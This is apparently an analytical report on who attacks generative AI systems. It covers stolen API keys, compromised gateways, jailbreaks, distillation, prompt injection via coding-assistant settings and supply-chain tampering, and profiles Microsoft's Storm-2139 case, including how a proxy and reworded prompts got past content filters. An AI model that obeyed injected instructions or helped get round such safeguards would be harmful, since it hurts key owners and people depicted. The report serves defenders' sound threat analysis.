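# Who attacks generative AI systems: profiles of threat actors from documented cases

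## What is attacked when a generative AI system is attacked?

A generative AI system is a model that produces text, images or code, together with the interface, credentials, tools and software through which people use it. Attackers often target these other parts rather than the model. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a recurring survey of how hackers use and attack AI, assesses that frontier models (the most capable on the market) remain hard to compromise directly, while the libraries, connectors and configuration files around them can be vulnerable. Google sells such a model, so it has an interest in saying that they are hard to compromise. But the break-ins that Microsoft and the security firm Sysdig have described also went through keys and surrounding software.

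A threat actor is a person, group or organisation that deliberately attacks a computer system or prepares to. One example is TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. In March 2026, it claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects. Following a single request through an AI system is the easiest way to see what such an actor can gain from it.

### The path of a request

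When a clerk at an insurance company logs in to the firm's AI assistant, her browser stores an access token, a temporary pass that saves her from entering her password again. Anyone who copies the token can use the assistant in her name. Google and Mandiant, its incident-response arm, saw an actor labelled UNC6993 collect tokens through a fake application portal. The portal sent users to the genuine website of a model service and got them to paste back data containing their live tokens, which let the attacker bypass both the password and the second login check. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes this case and a more modest kind of theft, in which people manipulate a customer-support chatbot into writing code for them at its operator's expense.

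The company's program forwards the clerk's request from the chat window, which contains no model, to a model provider. It attaches an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid model at the key owner's expense. Anyone who has the key can run up charges on the owner's account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article for the identity-security company Okta, describes a software architect who discovered in April that he had been billed for $25,000 of usage he never authorised. Attackers get keys through phishing, leaked source code, badly configured servers and web pages that include the key in code any visitor can read. According to the trade site SecurityBrief, Google's analysts reported in September that some credential-stealing malware now also searches for the configuration files of coding assistants (AI tools that read, write and sometimes run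 code on a developer's machine), which may contain keys in plain text.

LLMjacking means running models on someone else's account or hardware without permission, so that the victim pays. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), written for Sysdig, explains that the name joins LLM, for large language model, to the ending of older terms such as cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The bills grow much faster than with mining. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to models in about 24 hours, until the credentials were revoked. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations. Companies that make little use of AI are also at risk. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion in which the attacker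 got into a victim's cloud account through an exposed access token and then switched on the AI services there.

Free computing matters to attackers because good models are expensive. Google's analysts, quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), count the cost of premium models and fast hardware among the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found that some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people banned by a model provider and to buyers in sanctioned countries. A stolen key can be worth more than the official price to these customers, because they cannot buy access from the provider.

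The company's programs often reach the model provider through a gateway, a server that takes requests from many applications, chooses a model for each and attaches the real provider key. The applications themselves hold only "virtual keys", which the gateway issues and can restrict. This keeps the provider keys out of dozens of separate programs but puts them all in one place. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source product. The attacker probably got in through a part of the gateway that was exposed to the internet, then ran commands inside the gateway's own process and collected the secrets stored there: provider keys, the master key and the login for the gateway's database. The attacker used that login to copy the records of models and virtual keys, and also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners and left a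 way back in. *Google warnt*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, reports another incident, in which an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to turn restricted virtual keys into full administrator access.

Before the clerk's request reaches the model, the company's software adds a system prompt and passages that a retrieval system has found in the claimant's file. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which set the assistant's role and limits. Both additions are worth stealing, because the file holds personal data and the prompt may contain months of work. Data extortionists have begun to steal prompts. Infosecurity Magazine, summarising Google's September findings, reports that attackers stole models, prompts, source code and research from companies in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. An attacker who can edit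 the system prompt, not just read it, can change what the assistant tells every user.

Retrieval systems also need keys of their own, and these were almost the only target of one intrusion Microsoft described. The attacker broke into an installation of RAGFlow, a platform that finds documents and passes them to a model, and altered the code that handles model settings. Whenever an administrator entered a new provider key, the altered code sent the attacker a copy. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency mining in that case, so the attacker presumably thought the keys were worth more than the quick income from mining.

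### The model and its tools

Next, the model reads the assembled text and writes an answer. Its training makes it more likely to refuse certain requests, and separate filters may screen its input and output. An attacker at this point usually wants either output that the rules forbid or the model's own abilities.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. The simplest kind uses a false identity. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed an actor, UNC2814, telling Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor in order to look for flaws in internet router software. An auditor might send much the same request, so it is hard to block this kind of jailbreak without also refusing real auditors.

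An attacker can copy a model's abilities without getting it to produce any forbidden output. In a distillation attack, someone queries a model at scale without permission to train another model on its answers. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attack that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the summary that users normally see. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning. This sort of attacker may be a paying customer with a valid API key, and the loss falls on the developer rather than on other users.

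An assistant that can only write text can do no more than give the clerk a draft to read. Many assistants can also call tools, which search a database, send an email or run a program. They often connect to these tools through an MCP server, software that links models to other systems using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Morin warns that an intruder who takes over such a server may be able to move on to file systems and databases unrelated to AI. Workflow software, which chains automated tasks together, offers an even more direct route because it is built to run tasks. In the third of Microsoft's cases, the attacker probably bypassed the login of a workflow tool called Kestra, defined a new workflow and had the tool run it. The attacker could then look for secrets in neighbouring programs.

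Tools also make prompt injection dangerous. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. A claimant could slip a line into his letter telling the assistant to approve the claim. This can work because the operator's instructions, the clerk's question and the claimant's letter all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. The injected line yields a bad draft if the model only drafts replies, but it may give the attacker control of a machine if the model can run commands. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* reports that Google's analysts found such an attack in DUSTMAKER, malware that UNC6780 uses. DUSTMAKER hides instructions in folders where coding assistants keep their settings, to make the assistants run commands in the background.

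A supply-chain attack begins earlier than these attacks, which all take place while the system is running. The attacker tampers with software and so reaches everyone who installs it. TeamPCP's operation of March 2026 is the standard example. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the group got malicious code into public software projects, including LiteLLM, and the code stole cloud keys and other credentials from the machines developers use to build their programs. TeamPCP then made money from the credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. A company could lose its keys this way even if its own gateway was shut off from the internet, because the malicious code came in with software the company had chosen to install.

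Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies four main parts of the attack surface of a company's AI system: the model, the library that coordinates it, the outside applications it can call and the data it draws on. The incidents above suggest adding credentials as a separate part, since attackers stole them in nearly every case, even when they had no evident interest in what the model could do.

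### Target and instrument

An attack on an AI system is different from an attack that uses one, and Google's May survey covers the two in separate parts. Help Net Security reports that North Korean workers who apply for jobs at Western companies under false identities use language models to write their résumés and to sound convincing in interviews. In this case AI is the tool and the employer is the victim, while the model provider has merely served a customer it would not have wanted. In the theft of keys from RAGFlow, by contrast, the victim is the AI system's owner, and nobody has yet used a model to harm anyone else.

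In many cases, the attacker targets both the AI system and someone else. The likely eventual victims of UNC2814's research were the owners of routers, but the actor first had to deceive Gemini, which is an attack on the model's safeguards. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning supports this reading. According to the OECD's summary, its classes for generative AI include supply-chain attacks, prompt injection and misuse violations. Cisco explains misuse violations as an adversary using a model's capabilities for their own harmful ends.

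If every harmful use of a model counted as an attack on it, the false résumés would count too, and there would be no distinction between attacking a system and using one to cause harm. It seems better to ask whether the attacker overcame or took something that belonged to the system's owner, such as a safeguard, a login or the money for the bill. The false auditor meets that test, but the false résumés do not. Some cases can't be decided because key facts are missing. For example, Google found a server on which an automated program, connected to several language models, wrote and launched attacks; data on the server suggested an interest in French websites. It is unclear whether the operator paid for the API keys, which would make the model providers suppliers, or stole them, which would mean that an unknown company was paying for the attacks.

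Hijacking shows more clearly than deception that an AI system can be both a target and an instrument. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group, attacked cryptocurrency companies this year by approaching their staff as fake recruiters with AI-generated photographs. Once inside, the group changed a settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that starting the assistant downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting access. The group thus used AI-generated images to deceive staff, then attacked the developers' own AI assistant and used it against them. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's analysts on this combination. UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, took over hardware instead. According to Techzine, it ran open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download)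 on its victims' machines, where the commercial providers that monitor their customers could not see its activity.

This report covers cases in which an attacker targets an AI system, access to it, or its owner, whether or not they also harm someone else. One example is Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft accuses of selling illicit access to its image models. The report excludes the far larger number of crimes in which AI only makes the criminal's work easier.

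Google's reports shifted in focus from hackers' use of AI to attacks on AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November 2025, dealt chiefly with the former, and the February 2026 edition still recorded no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, persistent intruders, usually state-backed). By May Google was calling the software around AI models a primary target, and in November the Threat Intelligence Group published a separate study, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Attackers' behaviour changed less abruptly than this sequence suggests, because the February finding covered only one class of attacker and criminals had started earlier, with Morin dating the emergence of LLMjacking to May 2024.

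## What does a profile of an attacker record?

A threat-actor profile is a file in which a security team records what it knows and suspects about an attacker, under a label such as UNC2814 or Storm-2139. Defenders use profiles to judge what an attacker is likely to try next. Lawyers and police use them to connect a series of intrusions to someone they can sue or charge.

Much of the vocabulary comes from STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a machine-readable format that security teams use to exchange this kind of information. The standards organisation OASIS approved version 2.1 in June 2021, building on specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security had contributed (OASIS, 2021). The corrected text, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025), lists thirteen properties specific to threat actors, but only the name is compulsory. A valid profile can therefore contain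 little about a group beyond its name, and even a named group may be poorly understood.

### What each field is for

A profile gives the attacker's legal name, or a label if the name is unknown, along with any aliases. A prosecutor eventually needs to identify a person. Other readers need the aliases to tell when two reports concern the same group.

The entry for structure records whether the attacker is one person, a loose group or something like a company, and who does what. STIX lists seven roles, including the director who sets the goals, the malware author, the sponsor who pays and the operator who runs the servers. The trade in stolen model access could be split between one person who steals access keys and another who runs a service selling access through them. Arresting the thief would do little harm to the service if its operator can buy keys elsewhere.

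STIX distinguishes an attacker's motive from the goal. In OASIS's example, the goal is to steal credit card numbers and the motive is personal gain. The standard lists ten motives, including ideology, revenge, notoriety and coercion. It recommends recording them because motive can affect how hard and how long someone attacks. A vandal who wants attention, for example, may attack fiercely and then lose interest. Someone who resells access to models has customers to supply, and will presumably look for a new key when the old one stops working. Members of a group can also have their own motives. For example, an analyst at a company that spies on its rivals may work there only for the salary.

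OASIS also lists types of actor, which overlap. Two types fit attacks on AI systems well: the competitor, who copies a rival's intellectual property, and the private-sector actor, who develops and sells attack tools. The list includes insiders who do harm by accident, such as a developer who leaves a key in a public web page, although OASIS elsewhere defines threat actors by their malicious intent. By that definition, the careless developer belongs under "way in".

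For attacks on AI, the target entry should name both the thing attacked and its owner. A stolen key may belong to an insurer while the model belongs to a provider, and a profile that mentions only the model leaves out the insurer that paid. The way in is the weakness the attacker used first, and other companies can use this entry to learn what to fix. The methods entry records what the attacker did next. Attackers tend to keep the same habits from one victim to the next, so this entry helps analysts recognise them again.

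The damage entry covers the financial cost, the stolen data and any harm to third parties, and should include who measured each. The response entry records what the victim did and when. It can explain gaps elsewhere in the profile, because a company that wipes a hacked server to resume work also erases evidence of the attack. STIX stores incidents and countermeasures separately from the threat actor's record, so damage and response are easy to lose when someone copies only that record.

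### Skill, resources and access

A profile needs separate entries for an attacker's skill, resources and access. News reports often call an attacker "sophisticated", which can refer to talent, money or a lucky find. A beginner who comes across an insurer's API key can use an expensive model within seconds. An excellent programmer without a key first has to break into the gateway or deceive an employee, and may fail. Once the insurer revokes the key, the beginner lacks the skill to regain access, but the programmer can try again.

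OASIS separates skill from resources for a similar reason. A highly skilled attacker may have almost no money, and an unskilled one may be backed by a crime ring. The standard is not quite consistent, because its description of the resource field adds that a given level of resources implies at least a certain level of skill. That is plausible for an organisation, which can hire experts, but less so for the person who carried out an attack, so rating skill and resources independently seems safer. The standard has no separate field for a threat actor's access, although its list of actor types includes insiders.

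The scale for resources has six steps: individual, club, contest, team, organisation and government. A "contest" is a brief, perhaps anonymous, collaboration that ends when the participants reach a single goal. The scale for skill has seven:

- none: runs tools without understanding them
- minimal: uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses
- intermediate: handles attack toolkits competently
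- advanced: writes new tools for known vulnerabilities
- expert: also attacks unknown vulnerabilities
- innovator: works in a well-funded team that discovers vulnerabilities and develops new kinds of attack
- strategic: a state actor able to tamper with products before they reach the buyer

The skill field records the minimum skill needed to perform the attack. An expert who copies a key from a web page leaves the same traces as a beginner, so the entry for both should be "minimal" or close to it. An easy attack therefore reveals little about what the attacker could do against a better-defended victim.

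The top step has also aged badly. It reserves tampering with the supply chain for states, yet TeamPCP is a criminal group.

RAND, an American research organisation, combines skill, resources and access in one scale. It wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help AI companies and policymakers work out how much security it takes to protect a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from various kinds of thief. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts and covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not the misuse of legitimate APIs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the theft of research know-how and reprinted the scale's five "operational capacity" levels, which the table condenses.

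| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone |
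| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less money and expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; only the insider has access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
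| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level describes a single operation and its budget, so a capable group can appear at OC2 when it attacks casually and at a higher level when it makes more effort. The scale suits its original purpose of helping companies decide how much to spend on security, because they need to know roughly how strong an opponent they must withstand. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies by combining funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into a single measure.

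The simplification causes trouble at OC3, which groups a disgruntled researcher who has a valid login with a criminal gang of ten. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same, but the grouping is wrong for a profile because the two have hardly anything in common.

Cases of stolen keys fit the scale even less well. Taking a key from a web page requires no more than OC1, but Mandiant saw charges in a single day of more than ten times the whole budget of an OC2 operation. A profile should therefore give both the thief's own resources and the much larger ones that the stolen key provides.

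The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted reached a similar conclusion about weak attackers. They judged that attackers at every level, including OC1, could feasibly use exposed credentials, exploit misconfigurations, deceive staff and compromise the software supply chain. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. The experts were considering the theft of research secrets, but an exposed key is no harder to take for someone who only wants free use of a model. Their view of the software supply chain contradicts the "strategic" step in STIX, and TeamPCP's success suggests that they were closer to the truth.

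### Methods and effects

A profile can describe an attacker's methods using the terms in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS is the AI counterpart of MITRE's better-known ATT&CK, and both sort attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as prompt injection. If two security firms use the same catalogue, a reader can see whether they have described the same behaviour.

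RAND consulted both catalogues but made its own list of 38 ways to steal model weights, partly so that readers outside the security industry wouldn't have to learn more terminology. The list omits training-data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't cause code to run, because neither is likely to help someone steal weights. Many of the attackers who matter to ordinary users of AI depend on these techniques, so ATLAS is the better choice for profiling them.

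NIST's taxonomy deals with what an attack does to the model. The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, March 2025) sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the goals as stopping a system from working, making it give wrong results and extracting private data. The taxonomy adds misuse as a goal of attacks on generative AI.

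NIST uses "capability" to mean what the attacker can control or reach, such as the training data or the ability to send queries, so it is closer to access than to skill. *Hacking AI Systems*, an online summary, describes a range of knowledge from "white-box" attackers, who know the model's design, parameters and training data, to "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing and have to learn from the model's answers. Someone attacking a commercial model through its API is usually near the black-box end, while anyone attacking an open-weight model can inspect its parameters.

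These categories suit jailbreaks, prompt injection and distillation, but are much less useful for key theft, where the model may work as its developer intended and give harmless answers to an unauthorized user.

### Why one group has several names

A security team usually starts with a single intrusion, then notices that another one used the same server, malware or unusual sequence of steps. When the overlap seems too great for chance, the team groups the intrusions into a cluster and labels it. Google uses "UNC", short for "uncategorised", and Microsoft uses "Storm" with a number for groups that it has not yet fully identified. A number is sensible at this stage because the team can label the cluster without claiming to know who is responsible.

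If later evidence shows that two clusters have the same source, the team merges them and retires one label, though it still appears in older reports. Labels also change when a team learns enough to give a group a permanent name, or when a company replaces its naming system. For example, Mandiant first tracked the intruders behind the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as UNC2452, then in 2022 merged that cluster into APT29, its name for a Russian espionage group. Microsoft called the same intruders NOBELIUM until 2023, when it adopted names based on the weather and renamed them Midnight Blizzard.

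Each company uses its own names for groups because it sees different evidence, mostly from its own customers and products. One company's cluster may cover half of another's, or parts of two, so an alias in a profile is often only an approximate match. STIX lets analysts mark two records as duplicates, or as "related to" each other when they are less sure. Attackers also name themselves. UNC6780, for example, calls itself TeamPCP.

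STIX also distinguishes an intrusion set, which is a cluster of activity that appears to have one source, from a threat actor, which is the person or group behind it. According to OASIS, one actor may support several intrusion sets over time. The number of named intrusion sets is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers.

### Degrees of confidence

An analyst who finds a malicious file on a server may conclude that a particular group put it there. STIX, an OASIS standard, provides separate records for the observed file and for the claim to have seen the group. It uses links to record further conclusions. One link can attribute a set of intrusions to a threat actor, and another can attribute the actor to a real identity, for example the online name jay-sm17h to a man called John Smith.

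Each link can have its own confidence value from 0 to 100, and uncertainty compounds across links. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that jay-sm17h carried out the intrusions and, independently, 80% sure that jay-sm17h is Smith. She should be only about 64% sure (0.8 × 0.8) that Smith carried out the intrusions, ignoring the chance that he did so under another name.

Many analysts prefer words to numbers, so the standard includes conversion tables. On the simplest scale, low confidence covers values from 1 to 29, medium from 30 to 69 and high from 70 to 100. The tables also cover the wording that US intelligence agencies use. "Likely" becomes 70, which counts as high confidence on the simple scale. "Medium" becomes 50, the same value as "roughly even odds", although an analyst who reports medium confidence that a group was responsible probably means that it was more likely than not. These conversions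 can mislead because they use one number for both how probable a claim is and how good the evidence for it is, and strong evidence can support a probability of only 50%.

A threat actor's record has one confidence value for all its contents, so a well-documented method and a guess about motive look equally reliable. A separate value for each entry is better, especially because attributions often depend on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

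### An invented incident

This incident is invented. Fernhill Lamps, a small online shop, has a chatbot that helps customers choose light bulbs. A developer put the shop's API key into the code of the web page, where any visitor could read it. Eleven days later, the model provider warned the owner that charges on her account had reached $6,200 in 38 hours, when they were normally $40 a month. She revoked the key within an hour and took the chatbot offline for four days.

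The provider logged 41,000 requests from three addresses at a hosting company, spread over day and night. The first was a short request for a list of the models the key could use. The provider did not share the text of the others, and nothing in the shop's records could distinguish the thief from ordinary visitors to the page. A consultant opened a file labeled "Cluster 7".

| Field | Entry | Supported or guessed? |
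|---|---|---|
| Identity and aliases | Unknown; the consultant's label is Cluster 7 | No evidence of identity |
| Structure | One thief supplying a resale service | Guess, low confidence |
| Motive | Personal gain from selling access | Guess, low confidence: traffic at all hours suits many customers, but also one automated program |
| Resources | Use of three servers for two days, plus $6,200 of computing at the shop's expense | Supported as a minimum; the thief's other means are unknown |
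| Skill | At least "minimal" on the STIX scale | Supported as a minimum; no evidence of an upper limit |
| Access | A valid API key, and nothing else belonging to the shop | Key supported; the rest is a guess, medium confidence, until someone examines the shop's server |
| Target | The shop's paid account with the provider | Supported; that the thief chose this shop by chance is a guess, medium confidence |
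| Way in | The key in the page's code | Exposure supported; that the thief found it there is a guess, high confidence, as nobody has found another copy |
| Methods | A test of the key, then heavy use through three addresses | Supported by the provider's records |
| Damage | A bill of $6,200 and four days without the chatbot | Supported; any harm done with the model's answers is unknown |
| Response | The owner revoked the key and withdrew the chatbot | Supported |

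Nearly all the supported entries describe the theft, so the shop has learned very little about the thief. The operation needed no more than OC1, so the thief could be a bored teenager or a professional who collects hundreds of keys a week.

Suppose a bakery reports a similar bill a month later, with the same three addresses and the same test request. The consultant might add the second theft to Cluster 7 and become more confident that one person is responsible. But the addresses could belong to a service that buys keys from many thieves and tests each one on arrival. In that case, two people stole the keys, and the consultant has been tracking the service that bought them.

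## What does a full profile look like? The case of Storm-2139

The owner of Fernhill Lamps had only a bill and three network addresses as evidence. A company that runs models can see much more because requests pass through its own servers, and if it sues, a court can help it get records from other companies. Microsoft used both against Storm-2139, which it accuses of using stolen keys to sell access to its image models.

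Most of the profile comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which the company submitted to a federal court in Virginia on 27 February 2025. A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, so everything it says about the defendants' conduct is an allegation. Microsoft is also the victim, the investigator and the seller of the service, and it kept the images and prompts that would best support its main accusation out of its filings. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a post of the same day, Microsoft says it did this to stop them from circulating further, and that it does not name the celebrities in order to protect them. Those are good reasons, but outsiders have to take Microsoft's description of the images on trust.

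### From one stolen key to a lawsuit

According to a Microsoft feature article from May 2025, the case began on a Friday afternoon in July 2024, when the head of the company's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key. More stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material, and Microsoft began a much larger investigation.

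The complaint also dates the discovery to late July, and the fraud it describes begins on 26 July, a Friday. If this was the Friday in the article, the complaint's account starts when Microsoft noticed the misuse, and the misuse itself may have started earlier. Microsoft says it expects to find evidence of earlier fraud. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants used the stolen keys until September 2024 and would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced them.

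Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024. It filed the case under seal, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), presumably so that the defendants would have no time to move their servers or delete records. The court made the filings public on 10 January 2025. The first complaint identified the defendants only by the websites, keys and code they used. In that complaint, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft claimed that at least three of the ten supplied the service and lived outside the United States. Ten weeks after suing, the company placed one of the suppliers in Illinois. It had apparently been wrong about that person's location, which is a reason to treat the other locations in the profile as provisional.

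### Who belongs to the network?

Microsoft has three names for the group. Its threat analysts call it Storm-2139, its lawyers call it the "Azure Abuse Enterprise", and its list of past cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, lists it as "FizzDogg", which resembles one defendant's alias.

The February post divides the network into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. The table combines these tiers with the complaint's allegations and uses aliases, although Microsoft gives legal names for four of the people. The post lists Doe 2 and Doe 3 only as "John Doe", so their tiers are inferred from their countries.

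| Person | Tier | Apparent location | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 2 | Creator, probably | Illinois, US | Had access to the proxy software |
| CG-Dot | Creator | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, with what look like stolen Google keys |
| Fiz | Provider | Iran | Controlled the download page and source code of de3u, the program that users ran, and held stolen keys |
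| Doe 3, alias Sekrit | Provider, probably | Austria | Had links to a website that formed part of the network |
| Drago | Provider | United Kingdom | Had proxy addresses, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Microsoft's and other companies' services |
| Asakuri | Provider | Vietnam | Much the same as Drago |
| Does 4 to 7 | Users | Not stated | Made abusive images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent |
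| Does 8 to 10 | Users | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Entered Microsoft's systems unlawfully, but apparently made nothing that broke its content rules |

The tiers overlap. Microsoft counts Fiz as a provider, yet he allegedly controlled the source code of one of the two main tools. CG-Dot counts as a creator for adapting the proxy, but Drago and Asakuri also had adapted versions. The labels probably describe what each person mainly did.

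Microsoft dropped its civil claims against Doe 2 to avoid complications if prosecutors bring charges, but kept the right to sue again. The post also mentions another American, in Florida, who does not appear in the complaint. A profile based only on the current list of defendants would therefore miss two people whom Microsoft thinks were involved.

Microsoft accuses all seven users of using stolen access, but only Does 4 to 7 of making abusive images. On Microsoft's account, Does 8 to 10 stole computing time but made images within the rules, or at least Microsoft noticed no violations. The feature article of May 2025 blurs this distinction by stating that the complaint accuses "another 10 people" of making forbidden images. The complaint lists seven users and accuses only four of them of doing so.

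The post's diagram does not settle the number of users either. Its text description mentions six users but lists eight national flags, and neither Paraguay's nor Denmark's is among them. It also gives Asakuri a Chinese flag, though the post places him in Vietnam. Microsoft has therefore individually identified about seven to ten users, and the number who used the service is unknown.

A much larger figure, more than 3,500 users of a proxy, comes from an anonymous message sent to Microsoft's lawyers after the lawsuit became public. The sender was accusing other people of crimes. Microsoft reproduced the message in its post but doesn't endorse the number, and nothing in the complaint supports it.

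### How the keys, the client and the proxy worked together

Azure OpenAI Service lets companies pay to use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to the complaint, a company requests an image by sending the service a written description and its API key, a random string of 52 characters. The service checks the key, then runs filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. By default, it also rewrites the description to make it safer, for example if it mentions a public figure. OpenAI's image model DALL·E generates the image, the filters check it, and the service returns a link to it. The image file contains a provenance label, hidden from ordinary viewers, that identifies Microsoft's service as the source.

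In the scheme Microsoft alleges, the user had no account with the company. His side of the system was the client, a program called de3u, which had a simple form for describing the picture he wanted. De3u sent the description to the reverse proxy, which altered the request where necessary and passed it on to Azure. Together, the two programs supplied a stolen key and the other details that identified the victim's account, so the request looked like one from the victim's own software. The complaint doesn't make clear which program held the keys, so it's uncertain whether users could see them.

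Azure sent its answer back to the proxy. The proxy saved a copy of the picture on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia, recorded the prompt and forwarded the result to the user. If the filters had rejected the prompt, the proxy recorded that too.

The stolen key hid the user's lack of authorization, because Azure treats a request with a valid key as the customer's own. Azure connected only to the proxy, so Microsoft could not tell from the network connection who had asked for a picture or whether two pictures came from the same person. The client imitated the requests that legitimate software sends and tried to prevent Azure from rewriting the prompt. The tools could also remove the provenance label from a finished picture and insert their own. Changing the label could mislead only people who came across the picture later, since Azure had made the picture itself.

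Microsoft could still see the prompts and the pictures, because the prompts had to reach the model and, for most customers, the service stores both for up to thirty days so that Microsoft can look for abuse. A defender can therefore see what an intruder is doing before knowing who it is. If a manufacturer's account starts requesting pictures of film stars, for example, that is reason enough to check whether someone has stolen the key. Microsoft says in its May 2025 article that the provenance labels also helped its investigators establish where many of the images came from, so the users can't have removed the labels every time.

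The proxy hid its users from Microsoft, but whoever ran it could see everything that passed through it, including every customer's prompts and pictures. If investigators or a rival obtained the proxy's records, they could learn more about the users than Azure's logs would show.

### Skill, resources and motive

Users of de3u needed almost no skill. They filled in a form instead of writing code, and the program ran without a web server, so anyone who found the download page could start. Microsoft alleges that the suppliers also provided detailed instructions. The feedback was probably the most helpful feature. When Azure refused a prompt because of its content, de3u reported the reason, so the user could change the wording and try again. According to Microsoft's investigators, users shared the versions that worked. Some described a celebrity's appearance instead of giving the name, and others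 disguised forbidden words with unusual characters. Microsoft says it has since dealt with both tricks.

On the STIX scale, such a user would be at "none" or "minimal". The tools' developers rank higher. They built de3u on an open-source package, but it communicated with Azure through undocumented interfaces, so someone had to work out how these behaved. "Advanced" seems about right for the developers, and "intermediate" for those who adapted their work.

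Microsoft repeatedly calls the defendants "sophisticated", and the word serves a legal purpose. Most of the defendants live abroad, so the company has to explain why a court in Virginia should have power over them. Part of its explanation is that they chose web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that organisations in Reston, Virginia, manage both. Microsoft argues that people with so much technical knowledge must have understood that they would be relying on those organisations. Perhaps they did, but many competent programmers don't know where the .org registry has its office. A profile should estimate the defendants' skill from the tools rather than from Microsoft's description.

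The network's own resources look modest. The complaint describes a few web addresses, a rented computer, a commercial service for tunnelling traffic and the time of perhaps half a dozen people. Nothing it describes clearly required more than OC2, RAND's level for a professional hacker working alone. The owners of the stolen keys paid for the computing, which was the expensive part of the operation.

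Motives differ between the tiers. The suppliers allegedly sold access, which suggests personal gain, and Microsoft says the defendants also wanted to avoid the cost of a licence. Does 4 to 7 wanted pictures that the service forbids. They could presumably have opened their own accounts, but they would have had to give their names and risk losing the accounts. The motives of Does 8 to 10 are less clear. The obvious guess is that they wanted to use a costly model for free, and Microsoft offers no other explanation.

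### What the victims lost

Microsoft alleges that the defendants made "thousands" of harmful images but has published no exact total. The May 2025 article describes images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. Microsoft does not say how many were sexual, so it would be wrong to report thousands of fake nude pictures. It has also not said how many people the images depict, how many images reached the public or how many people saw them.

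The people in the pictures may have suffered the worst harm, but the public record contains less about them than about any other victims. Microsoft says that it shared information about the images and the case with "known victims", which leaves open how many it could not identify. The company's head of digital safety says that such pictures can damage someone's health, social life and income, and that some victims spend much of their lives trying to get an image taken down. She was speaking of victims in general, not of the celebrities in this case, who have no claims in the suit. All seven claims belong to Microsoft, which would receive any damages.

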